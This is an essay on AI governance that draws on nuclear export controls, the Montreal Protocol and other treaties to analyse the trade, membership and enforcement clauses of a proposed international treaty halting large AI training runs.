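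India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 and called it a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, in return for a promise of peaceful use. The next year, seven supplier governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France was not yet a party to the NPT, so the group included an important exporter that the treaty did not bind.

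The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1978 guidelines required formal assurances from buyers and urged caution over exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce material for bombs. They did not require a buyer to open all its facilities to inspection. The group was then inactive until 1991, according to its official history, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

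The group revived largely because Iraq, an NPT party, had bought industrial equipment that was not on the list and used it to make items that were. At Warsaw in 1992, members added a second list for such dual-use goods and agreed to tell each other when they refused a sale. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this the "no undercut" policy, because other members can then refuse the same buyer. Members also agreed to sell trigger-list goods to a state without recognized nuclear weapons only if it accepted inspection of all its nuclear activities. This condition shut out India, Pakistan and Israel, because the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested before 1967.

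India had already lost suppliers by then. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation after the test. The United States stopped delivering fuel for the reactors that American companies had built at Tarapur, near Mumbai, but France took over the deliveries in the 1980s. China later sold fuel for them, as did Russia, over the objections of most other members of the group. India had planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but had less than 3,000, partly for lack of money. By 2008 a uranium shortage had cut the output of India's reactors to around half their capacity.

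India's weapons program suffered much less. A bomb takes a few kilograms of plutonium, which one research reactor can produce, and India built a larger reactor of its own in the 1980s. It announced five more nuclear tests in May 1998.

This precedent is more encouraging for a halt treaty than it looks. Nuclear weapons needed very little imported fuel compared with civilian power stations, whereas with present methods the largest and most worrying AI training runs need the most chips. A chip shortage would therefore stop those runs first, although it would do little about a run just above the cap.

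In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its 1992 condition that buyers without recognized nuclear-weapon status put all their nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection. The United States had sought the exemption after a 2005 agreement with New Delhi, and several smaller members objected before agreeing. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under IAEA inspection and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Members may now sell to the inspected sites, and they report the sales they approve.

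India classified 14 of its 22 power reactors as civilian. Critics objected that foreign uranium for those 14 would free India's own uranium for bombs. They also complained that India had obtained, without joining the NPT, most of the trade that other states had renounced nuclear weapons to get. The Nuclear Suppliers Group later took back part of India's exemption. *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2011) explains that members should no longer transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to any state outside the NPT. India applied to join the group in 2016, but new members need the consent of every existing member, and China has withheld its consent.

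Article VI of the MIRI draft presumes that exports will be denied but gives no test for overcoming that presumption. Any of these rules could supply one. Suppose Brazil, outside the treaty, orders 5,000 H100s. Under the Zangger Committee's conditions, Brazil would get them if inspectors could monitor those 5,000 chips. It could then move its harmless work onto the inspected chips and use its other chips for a forbidden run, just as India could save its own uranium for weapons. The Indian exemption would have the same flaw, because Brazil could declare some clusters civilian and keep the rest closed to inspectors. Under the 1992 condition, Brazil would have to open every large cluster to inspection. Only that condition suits a halt, but a state that met it would already have accepted a large part of the treaty.

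### Pakistan and the Khan network

France agreed in 1976 to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant but withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. By then Pakistan had another route to the bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He took home designs for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, and he knew who made the parts.

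A. Q. Khan's agents ordered parts for Pakistan's centrifuges separately from European and American companies. Many were not on any control list. One British firm shipped the electrical inverters that drive centrifuges before Britain controlled their export. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, two weeks after India.

Khan also became a supplier. In 2004 he admitted running a smuggling ring, which had provided centrifuges to at least three countries, according to Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*. Those countries were Iran, Libya and North Korea. A workshop in Malaysia, which has never belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made parts for Libya. The group responded in 2004 with a "catch-all" rule, which lets governments stop exports of unlisted items that the buyer may want for a nuclear weapons program.

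Smuggled chips are easier to use than smuggled centrifuge parts. An H100 works as soon as someone installs it, while Libya received thousands of centrifuge parts and never got an enrichment plant running. But A. Q. Khan's network could have parts made in ordinary workshops, which can't make an H100. Chip smugglers would have to keep diverting chips from a few factories, so inspectors who tracked each chip from the factory would have a much better chance of cutting off the supply.

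The group's members have no remedy when one of them openly ignores the 1992 condition. China joined in 2004 and has since built several power reactors in Pakistan. It argued that agreements made before it joined covered the earlier ones. This argument is much harder to make for the two large reactors at Karachi that entered service in 2021 and 2022, or for one at Chashma that China began building in 2024. Other members objected, but China went ahead. The reactors are under IAEA inspection, so the sales meet the Zangger Committee's older conditions but not the group's stricter 1992 condition.

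### What researchers have measured

Supplier groups look effective when judged by the number of states that acquired nuclear weapons. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that buyers get bomb technology when several exporters compete, because each exporter fears losing the contract if it sets strict conditions. She identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants up to 2014 and compared the number of competing suppliers with the spread of weapons. Seven of the ten states that acquired nuclear weapons did so between 1945 and 1974. Two followed between 1975 and 1990, when the United States and the Soviet Union were cooperating in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. North Korea was the only addition from 1991 to 2014, and South Africa gave up its weapons.

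Gheorghe leaves the United States and Britain off her list of states that the nuclear market helped. Without them, five states acquired weapons in the 30 years to 1974, or one every six years, and two in the next 16 years, or one every eight. With so few cases, that difference could easily be chance. The drop after 1990 is larger, but the end of the Cold War and the spread of NPT membership may explain much of it. Her evidence on the trade itself is better. Before 1975 exporters sold enrichment and reprocessing technology with few restrictions, and afterwards such sales became rare.

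Her model also makes the groups look stronger than they are. It assumes that one member's objection stops a sale, which was true of CoCom. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group states that it takes no collective decisions on license applications, and China supplied reactors to Pakistan despite other members' objections.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineering professor at MIT, reached a much gloomier conclusion in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He examined the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and found that the basic centrifuge of the 1960s is now within reach of nearly every state, without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. More than a dozen countries had developed centrifuges independently. In his account,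 the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, and the remaining difficulty is managing a research program. He says Libya's own institutions held it back, and possibly Iraq's did too.

A declassified American study from the Cold War, published by the National Security Archive (2022), sorted countries into three groups by technical skill and industrial activity. It judged that those without a weapons program could feasibly enrich uranium in a small centrifuge plant.

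If Kemp is right, a shortage of willing suppliers cannot be the main reason why so few states have the bomb. Most of the countries in his study could have built one but did not, which he attributes mainly to their economic and security ties with states that oppose proliferation. Kemp counts states that could make centrifuges, while Gheorghe counts states that finished weapons, so Kemp's work is better evidence about what an embargo can physically prevent. It does not rule out that export controls discouraged some governments with only a weak interest in the bomb by making it harder to build.

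Iraq is a hard case for both Kemp and Gheorghe. Woodslane's *Market of Doom*, a bookseller's summary of Gheorghe's later book, describes Iraq as a latecomer that met united supplier discipline. But ExportControls.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* says Iraq began its centrifuge program in 1987 from an old, unclassified American design. It soon had trouble making the components and got help from the German firm H+H. Iraq could start without a supplier, as Kemp would expect, but it needed foreign companies to make progress.

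Exporters' motives also affect how long they keep to export limits. A statistical study of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000, which the Rising Powers Initiative summarizes, found that states gave nuclear help mainly to strengthen allies, enemies of their enemies, and fellow democracies. It found very little evidence that nonproliferation norms explained the pattern. China's reactors for Pakistan and the American exemption for India came after the study period, and both fit its finding.

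### The complaint of technology denial

Developing countries have objected for decades that a club of exporters writes the rules for everyone else. Article IV of the NPT gives them a legal basis for the complaint, since it recognizes every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment. The NPT Briefing Book records that the parties' 2000 review conference asked that suppliers' guidelines not "hamper the development of nuclear energy for peaceful uses by States parties".

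The Nuclear Suppliers Group replies that its members give the same assurances as other importers. It adds that members have refused few NPT parties and that almost all refusals involved states with uninspected nuclear programs. Outsiders cannot check this claim because the group's discussions are confidential, and a count of refusals leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected to be refused. The reply is still good in principle, because a state that accepts full inspection can expect to buy.

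That reply could not justify Article VI. A non-party that opened every cluster to inspectors and stayed below the cap would still face a presumption of denial. Its government could fairly say that the parties were punishing it for staying out of the treaty, not for doing anything dangerous. It would have no equivalent of Article IV, so it would have to argue from trade law or fairness.

### When supplier groups worked, and whether chips qualify

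Supplier groups have worked best when every important exporter belonged. According to the National Security Archive, American officials feared early in the centrifuge's history that keeping their own work secret would be pointless if Dutch or West German designs stayed unclassified, and Brazil had already bought some machines. Because so few companies make AI chips, a supplier group could include the important exporters more fully than was ever possible for nuclear technology, as long as China takes part.

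Export controls also work only if buyers cannot make the goods themselves. A 1960s centrifuge is a simple machine by modern standards, while an advanced chip needs a factory that costs billions of dollars and lithography machines that only ASML makes. Few non-parties could build such a factory within a decade, even with stolen designs. This barrier may not last, though, and Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes supply-chain bottlenecks more likely to loosen.

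Controls are easier to apply to goods that officials can recognize. The trigger list worked because it covered equipment designed for nuclear use, and Iraq got around it by buying general industrial equipment. AI chips are specialized enough for officials to recognize. Determining how a buyer will use them is harder, because the same chip can train a forbidden model or run a hospital's software. Nuclear suppliers solved a similar problem by having IAEA inspectors check the buyer's facilities. The IAEA had existed for 13 years when the NPT entered into force, but no comparable body exists for chips.

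AI chips are harder to control than reactors because so many more are sold. Gheorghe's chronology lists fewer than 1,500 reactors over about 70 years, and each sale needed government approval. AI chips sell by the million, and a few dozen could disappear from a shipment without much notice. This is the best argument for tracking every chip from the factory. No supplier group has tried that for any product on this scale.

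Export controls depend most on agreement among the great powers. In Gheorghe's theory, two great powers regulate exports weakly when their rivalry is intense but can regulate them well when it is milder. American chip controls resemble CoCom, through which the Western bloc withheld technology from the Soviet bloc. A halt treaty would need something closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, with China among the enforcers. The United States and the Soviet Union helped form that group in 1975, a year after India's nuclear test, while they were still adversaries. Both already had nuclear weapons, however, and were only keeping other states from getting them. A halt treaty would also require the United States and China to give up their own largest training runs.

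The Nuclear Suppliers Group also shows that exporters can coordinate without all joining the same treaty. France helped found the group 17 years before joining the NPT, and any state can declare that it follows the group's guidelines without becoming a member. Taiwan belongs to none of the existing export-control groups but has modeled its own control list on theirs. If the halt treaty's parties set up a separate supplier group for chips, Taiwan could declare that it follows the group's rules without joining, and China would not have to accept Taiwan as a member of the group or a party to the treaty.

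## Trade clauses and benefits that draw states into a treaty

A treaty that bars sales of certain goods to outsiders can weaken them and give them a reason to join. The chip ban in the MIRI draft would do both. If Brazil could not buy 5,000 H100s, any Brazilian AI project would move more slowly. The draft presumes approval for sales between parties, so Brazil could get chips more easily by joining. The ban would weaken Brazil even if Brazil never joined, but it would persuade Brazil to join only if members could count on getting chips and joining were less of a burden than doing without them. Supplier groups have mostly refused sales to weaken outsiders, while some environmental and arms control treaties have also done so to recruit them.

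### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. UNEP's *Article 4*, the amended text on the United Nations Environment Programme's website, sets out what parties must do about trade with states that stay out:

- They had to ban imports of the original controlled chemicals from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993.
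- They had to list products containing those chemicals and ban imports of them too. The list took effect in 1992 and included refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosols.
- They must discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals, and offer no new subsidies, credit or insurance for plants that would help non-parties make them.

The ban on exporting CFCs to non-parties hurt those that made none of their own. The import bans worked mainly as an incentive to join, because a country that exported refrigerators would lose its biggest markets by staying out. They also stopped manufacturers from moving to a non-party and selling back to members.

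The parties also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards that a factory had cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. A customs officer could not have determined from the finished board how the factory had cleaned it.

Non-parties could keep trading with the parties if they followed the same rules. Under paragraph 8, a meeting of the parties must find, from data the non-party submits, that it fully complies with the Protocol's controls, including the restrictions on trade with other non-parties. One of the decisions listed with UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* applied this exemption to Colombia, which joined soon afterwards. Taiwan, which could not join, phased out CFCs on the industrial countries' timetable to avoid the trade bans.

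Paragraph 8 would supply the test that Article VI of the MIRI draft lacks and would also require outsiders to refuse chips to other outsiders. Some states would have less reason to join, but the parties would lose little because those states would already be following the rules that matter.

Besides market access, developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years before the controls applied to them. In 1990 the parties also created a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the cost of switching to substitutes. It began with $160 million for three years and a promise of $80 million more if China and India joined. It has since approved more than $4 billion in funding.

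A grace period would not suit a halt treaty. Ozone damage builds up gradually, so ten more years of low CFC use in poor countries did limited harm, but a halt treaty's drafters fear the harm a single training run could do. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic study of the Montreal Protocol, argues that the ten-year grace period made even the ozone agreement unstable, and that developing countries could have bargained for more money than they got. A fund would avoid both the delay and the instability, and the parties could release its money in stages as inspectors confirmed compliance.

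### Did the trade clause work?

Every UN member now belongs to the Protocol, but it is hard to tell how much the trade clause contributed. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and refrigerators, joined in February 1992, three months before the product list took effect. China and India had held out for money and joined in 1991 and 1992, after the parties agreed on the fund. Scientific findings were also becoming more alarming in those years, and chemical companies were bringing substitutes to market, which made joining cheaper for everyone.

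Wagner (2016) provides a way to study the question through ratification dates. His model treats membership as a game in which each government decides, period by period, whether to join. If governments mainly want to benefit from other countries' efforts, each new member gives the rest less reason to hurry. But if the trade clause matters, each new member increases the trade that non-members lose, so ratifications should speed one another up. Even if they did, the trade clause might not be the cause, because governments also follow their neighbors and were all responding to the same news about the ozone layer.

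### Chemicals and hazardous waste

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 limits trade more strictly for more dangerous chemicals. Parties may transfer nerve agents and other chemicals on its strictest list only to one another, and only for purposes such as medical research. Since April 2000, they have also had to trade only with one another in chemicals on a second list, mostly weapon ingredients with modest commercial uses. They may sell chemicals on a third list, which industry uses in bulk, to non-parties whose governments certify how the chemicals will be used and promise that nobody will resell them.

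These limits put pressure on the United States. Its chemical industry's trade association estimated that staying out could cost up to $600 million a year in exports, and the Senate approved the Convention on April 24, 1997, five days before it entered into force. Joining required little further sacrifice, because the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons. The same limits have not led Egypt to join or Israel, which has signed, to ratify. For both governments, regional security matters more than any trade in chemicals.

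The Basel Convention of 1989 bans trade in hazardous waste between parties and non-parties. Article 11 allows this trade under separate agreements whose environmental standards are no weaker than the Convention's. The United States signed the Convention in 1990 but has never ratified it, and has little reason to, because it still trades waste with Canada, Mexico and other industrial countries under such agreements. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* suggests that negotiators of a plastics treaty consider a complete ban on importing plastic materials, products and waste from non-parties.

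| Treaty | What parties may not trade with outsiders | How an outsider can still trade |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone-damaging chemicals and listed products containing them | The parties jointly find that it meets the controls |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemicals on the two strictest lists | It certifies the use of less dangerous chemicals |
| Basel Convention | Hazardous and household waste | It makes a separate agreement with equivalent standards |
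| MIRI draft | AI chips and chipmaking machines, by presumption | The draft states no test |

The Basel Convention's exception, which lets each party make its own agreement with an outsider, would be a poor model for chips. A large customer could get nearly everything it wanted from friendly suppliers. The Montreal Protocol's exemption is safer because the parties decide together whether the outsider meets the treaty's rules.

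### Why trade limits can hold a treaty together

Economists attribute the difficulty of such treaties to free riding, in which a country benefits from other countries' efforts without contributing. Suppose that 100 identical countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 3.5, and that each country's cut gives every country a benefit of 1. If all of them cut, each gains 100 − 3.5 = 96.5. But a country that stops cutting saves 3.5 and loses only 1, so each has an incentive to leave.

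In the 1990s the economist Scott Barrett worked out which treaties hold despite this temptation. In this example, four members each gain 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one left, the remaining three would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 and would abandon the treaty, so all four stay. With five or more members, one can leave while the others carry on. Four is therefore the only stable number, and the other 96 countries free-ride.

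Barrett also showed how a trade clause can change the result. A country that joins loses 3.5 by making its cut and gains 1 from the cut's benefit, a net loss of 2.5 before trade. If each member gains 0.1 from open trade with each other member, and outsiders lose this trade, then joining a treaty with *m* members brings trade worth 0.1 × *m*. Once more than 25 countries have joined, every remaining country gains by joining, and a treaty of 100 is stable. With fewer members, the trade is worth too little to offset the loss, and the treaty stays small.

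Treaties often require a minimum number of ratifications before they take effect. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it controlled. The threat to cut off trade with non-members also has to be credible, which is harder because members lose sales too. The protocol's import bans protected members' own industries, which made it easier to believe that governments would apply them.

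William Nordhaus, another economist, tested this idea with simulations in a 2015 article on climate clubs. Members of his club adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Without a tariff, the 15 regions in the simulations did almost nothing beyond what they would have done alone. The tariff needed to bring regions in rose with the cost of the obligation. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2 percent was enough to bring in every region. A price of $50 needed a considerably higher tariff, and at $100 even a 10 percent tariff left many regions outside.

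Countries differ far more in what they would lose from an AI halt than they did in what they lost by cutting CFCs. Brazil has no frontier AI company, so it would give up little by accepting the cap, and access to chips could easily outweigh the loss. A government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant would give up far more than trade is worth to it. A trade clause is therefore likely to attract the states that worry the drafters least.

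On the drafters' premises, free riding is also less of a problem than it is for climate agreements. A state that believes a single superintelligence would kill everyone sees no gain in building one while others refrain, though it might still leave the expense of inspections and sanctions to others. The states hardest to bring in would be those that doubt the danger or believe they could control the system. A trade clause can make building one less attractive to them without changing their beliefs.

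### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, apply the trade approach to AI without a halt. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. Its officials would check whether a country had adopted minimum safety rules and could enforce them, and national regulators would deal with the companies. Each certified country would then do two things under its own laws:

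1. It would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions.
2. It would refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

One proposed model comes from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well states oversee their airlines and publishes the results, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar airlines from countries that fall short. ICAO does not impose penalties itself, but losing access to the American market is a serious threat.

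The proposal also addresses free riding in enforcement, since governments often leave punishing violators to others. Trager and colleagues would let the organization require the trade restrictions as a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified jurisdiction could lose its own certificate. The Montreal exemption has a similar condition. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that one large market could leave and cause others to follow, which would make the scheme voluntary.

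A 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues has been cited as evidence that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to work. But the successful treaties in that study were mostly about trade or finance, so it is weaker evidence that adding a trade clause would help a safety treaty.

The scheme's import restrictions are hard to enforce because a car part designed with an uncertified model looks like any other part. The same problem stopped the Montreal parties from banning goods made with CFCs. Software also crosses borders without going through customs, and Trager and colleagues accept that export control methods would have to adapt to it. Controls on chips and on access to data centers are more practical, so most of the incentive to join would have to come from them.

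The rules a country must accept are also much lighter than a halt. Trager and colleagues suggest, for example, that governments license training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which the MIRI draft would ban, and data centers with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The Trager scheme covers only civilian AI, because its authors expect agreement on military systems to take longer, so a government could move a dangerous project into its defense ministry. The part useful to a halt treaty is the method of letting outsiders qualify for trade by meeting published standards.

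Small countries might want to comply but lack the staff to inspect data centers. Trager and colleagues would let them ask the organization to monitor their companies directly, while each country kept the power to impose penalties. A halt treaty would need a similar service if states such as Malaysia were expected to guarantee what happened in foreign-owned data centers on their territory.

### Computing access and security guarantees

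Scher and colleagues would offer new members access to AI infrastructure, but their draft gives that offer little substance. Under Article VII, a party may keep using AI chips if inspectors can verify what the chips are doing, but the technical body can order them switched off whenever its verification methods are not good enough. The draft does not promise any party a minimum amount of computing capacity.

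The coalition could afford to promise poorer member states a shared pool of AI chips. One percent of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 is 160,000, which would cost about $5 billion at that year's price. That is similar to the total the ozone fund has approved in more than three decades. Hospitals, universities and companies in those states could share the chips. Scher and colleagues point out that linking chips with slow cables leaves them able to run existing models but makes large training runs impractical. Chips set up this way would be fairly safe to give away.

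If India or France wanted its own frontier model, joining would prevent it from catching up with the United States and China, although they would also stop training larger models and so could not pull further ahead. Companies could keep using models they had trained before the halt, and most of the strongest belong to American or Chinese developers. Article XIII gives parties no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. India could run openly released models and adapt them within the limit of 10^23 FLOP, but it would depend on foreign companies for anything stronger.

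The coalition could improve its offer by guaranteeing access to the best existing models through several suppliers, under contracts that no single government could cancel. That would satisfy a state that wants the services but not one that wants independence, because access would still depend on decisions made abroad. India turned down a comparable bargain when it stayed out of the NPT.

Security guarantees might matter more to such a state. American protection is one reason Japan, South Korea and West Germany never built nuclear weapons, although all three could have. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every party the right to request help if someone uses or threatens to use chemical weapons against it. A halt treaty could commit the coalition to act against any outsider that threatened a member with advanced AI.

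Such promises have a mixed record. After Russia, Britain and the United States gave it security assurances in 1994, Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. A joint American and Chinese guarantee would be worth little to Taiwan, or to India, which has a disputed border with China. Membership also does not protect a state from the treaty's enforcers, because Article XII allows Protective Actions against parties as well as non-parties.

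### A treaty run by two governments

A government could accept everything MIRI's researchers believe about superintelligence and still refuse their treaty as unfair. The United States and China would make and amend the rules, although their companies created most of the danger. They would also learn a great deal about everyone else. To train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a company in another member state would have to open all its training code and data to review. American and Chinese officials could interview that country's researchers and place auditors in its high-risk organizations. India has criticized the NPT for decades on similar grounds, because it allows some states a technology that it denies to others.

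Defenders of the two-power design can point out that, unlike the nuclear powers under the NPT, the United States and China would accept the same limits as everyone else and would give up the most. Under the November version, the two countries would also pay for the institution, while the treaty text accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would charge every party on a scale based on UN contributions. Defenders can also argue that a halt benefits people in every country if the danger is real, and that two governments can respond to a new threat faster than 190.

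These replies justify giving the United States and China a veto and the power to act quickly, but not denying other parties a vote on permanent changes to their own obligations. The book version at least gives every party one vote in a conference. The Montreal Protocol is more careful. A two-thirds vote of its parties, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, can tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A state that declines is treated as a non-party for that chemical alone, and parties may have to restrict trade in the chemical with it.

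A halt treaty could combine these methods. The technical body would keep its power to lower the cap for 30 days in an emergency. After that, a change would need the consent of the United States, China and a majority of the other parties. Either country could then block a change, but the two could not impose a stricter rule without support from most of the others. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. As a further safeguard, Trager and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI, while keeping seats for states without frontier companies. A country that caught up would gain influence without a change to the treaty.

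### Joining under threat

An unfair treaty can still be binding under international law. But Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids consent obtained by an unlawful threat or use of force. Suppose a Gulf state with 100,000 H100s joined the halt treaty after American officials warned that its data center would otherwise become a target. To escape the treaty, its government would have to show that the warning was an unlawful threat of force and that it caused the state to join.

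In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ explained that declaring a readiness to use force is an unlawful threat if using that force would be unlawful. Warning a state about a Protective Action that the Charter permits does not invalidate the state's consent to the treaty.

The coalition would argue that states could join or stay out freely, because Article XII threatens them for trying to build superintelligence, not for refusing to join. A state that stayed out and trained nothing above the cap would not be threatened. That argument is sound if the coalition applies Article XII narrowly. It fails on the broad reading, under which a non-party could become a target for holding more than 16 undeclared H100-equivalents. The Gulf state could then keep its chips safely only by joining.

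It would be hard to prove that the threat caused the state to join. In a fisheries dispute, Iceland suggested that it had made a 1961 agreement with Britain under pressure from the Royal Navy. The ICJ accepted in 1973 that a treaty concluded under the threat of force is void, but refused to act on a vague accusation without evidence. No international court appears to have declared a treaty void under Article 52.

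Economic pressure is much safer for the coalition than military threats, because Article 52 does not cover it. A government that joined because it could not buy chips or feared sanctions would therefore be bound. If it faced both a chip ban and a military threat, Article 52 does not specify how much the threat must have contributed to its decision for the treaty to be void.

If a state showed that it had been coerced into joining, the halt treaty would remain in force among the other parties under Article 69 of the Convention. But Article 44 would not let them hold the coerced state to even the reasonable parts, such as the training cap. Under Article 45, a state can lose some objections by going along with a treaty for years, but it cannot lose the objection that it was coerced by force. A later government could therefore claim that the state had never been a party, leave without 12 months'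 notice and demand the state's chips back. The coalition could reduce this risk by withdrawing any threat and asking the state to consent again.

Syria's accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for a state joining a treaty under threat of force. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened to strike, and Syria joined within weeks. The UN Security Council endorsed the plan to destroy its weapons, and other governments treated its membership as valid. Syria gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals, but it had not declared everything, and investigators appointed by the UN and the Convention's inspection body held it responsible for another sarin attack in 2017. A government that surrendered its data centers under threat would have the same reason to hide some of its chips, and a cluster of 1,000 might go unnoticed.

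## Who may decide that a non-party's project is a threat

A state outside a halt treaty cannot break it, so parties that wanted to act against a large training run in Brazil, say, would have to show that the run was dangerous. That is much harder than showing a breach, because an inspector can check whether a run exceeds a limit on computation, but there is no agreed test for whether it is heading toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but they settled for a limit on computation.

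Each state could decide for itself whether a non-party's project is a threat, or the treaty's council or the UN Security Council could decide. They differ in how fast they can act, what they stand to gain from the decision, and whether the non-party has to obey it.

### Each state for itself

The MIRI draft leaves the decision to the party that wants to act. Article XII requires "credible evidence" but does not define the phrase or specify who must find the evidence credible. On the weakest reading, one defector's report would be enough. The public statement that must accompany a Protective Action need not include the evidence.

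International courts demand much stronger evidence. In 1988 a mine damaged an American warship in the Persian Gulf, and the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. Searchers had found mines in the same area with serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. In 2003 the ICJ called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the American justification. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the Court held that a state may rely on circumstantial evidence when it cannot collect proof because another government controls the territory, as long as the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. That would be a sensible standard for a closed data center, and the drafters could write it into Article XII.

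States that judge their own evidence have acted on weaker evidence. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, largely because a soil sample from near the site appeared to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed the request. Some American officials later doubted the evidence.

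No agreement can stop a party from acting when it thinks its security requires it, as Scher and colleagues concede, but a treaty can still affect how many other governments support the action. The United States and China, which are best able to act, are also home to the companies that would lose most from a new competitor. A rule that let either of them decide alone would invite suspicion even when the evidence was good.

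The main argument for letting each state decide is speed. It would be strong if short runs just above the cap were dangerous, but a run on the scale of recent frontier models would take 100,000 H100s about two months, and a five-day hearing would take less than a tenth of that time. The argument becomes somewhat stronger if better algorithms shorten dangerous runs.

### The treaty's own council

Under the November version of the draft, the United States and China would both have to agree before their council could find a project dangerous. This would protect a non-party that was close to one of them. It would do less for India or Brazil, because both council members might be glad to have no third competitor. In the version that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the council could decide by majority. That version leaves the details of council seats to an unwritten annex, so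 it is unclear whether Russia, for example, would keep its reserved seat if it stayed out of the treaty.

A finding by either council would bind only the parties. The council could ask all the parties to stop servicing Brazil's cluster, but it could not order Brazil to switch the cluster off or let inspectors in.

A treaty body could be more useful for establishing facts. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure that the MIRI draft lacks. If someone alleges the use of chemical weapons in a state outside the Convention, its inspection body must work with the UN Secretary-General, who has separate authority to investigate. Syria had not yet joined in March 2013, when it asked the UN to investigate an attack near Aleppo. A UN team that included experts from the inspection body was already in Damascus when the attack of August 21 took place, and within four weeks it confirmed that sarin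 had been used. The team had no mandate to identify the attacker.

A halt treaty could lend its inspectors to the Secretary-General in the same way. Scher and colleagues borrow a related idea from the Convention, though only in their notes. The council they propose could pass its recommendations to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

### How the Security Council binds an outsider

The Security Council is the only one of the three whose decision a non-party would have to obey. Suppose that the Council took up the Brazilian project. Its powers under the UN Charter would work in these steps:

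1. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It does not need to find that Brazil has broken any rule.
2. Under Article 41, it can order measures short of force. The article's examples include cutting trade and communications, but the list is open-ended. The Council could order every state to stop selling Brazil AI chips, or order Brazil to admit inspectors.
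3. Under Article 42, it can turn to force if it considers those measures inadequate. It has no army, so in practice it authorizes willing states to act, as it did in 1990 after Iraq invaded Kuwait.
4. Under Article 25, UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Brazil accepted this duty when it joined the UN in 1945.
5. Under Article 103, duties under the Charter prevail over duties under any other agreement. A country that had promised Brazil free trade in chips would have to apply the embargo anyway.

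Article 2 of the Charter keeps the UN out of domestic affairs but makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII (Articles 39 to 51), so Brazil could not object that a data center on its own soil is a domestic matter. The Council normally creates a duty when it "decides" something, but not when it "urges" or "calls upon" states to act.

The ICJ applied Article 103 in 1992, when the United States and Britain wanted Libya to hand over two men accused of blowing up an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya argued that an aviation treaty let it try the men at home. The Council ordered Libya to comply, and the Court declined to protect Libya's treaty rights while the case was pending, because the Council's decision appeared to prevail over them.

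Taiwan is an exception here too. It is not a UN member, so Article 25 does not bind it, but UN members would have to apply any measures the Council ordered against it.

### North Korea after it left the NPT

The Council has already imposed a treaty's duties on a state that claimed to have left it. On October 14, 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, in which it found "a clear threat to international peace and security" and ordered sanctions. It also decided that North Korea must give up its nuclear weapons and act strictly in accordance with the obligations of NPT parties. The Council could likewise require a state outside a halt treaty to observe the cap.

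Resolution 1718 is only a partial precedent for the Protective Actions that Scher and colleagues propose. The Security Council acted collectively, and it specified that its measures came under Article 41, which does not cover force.

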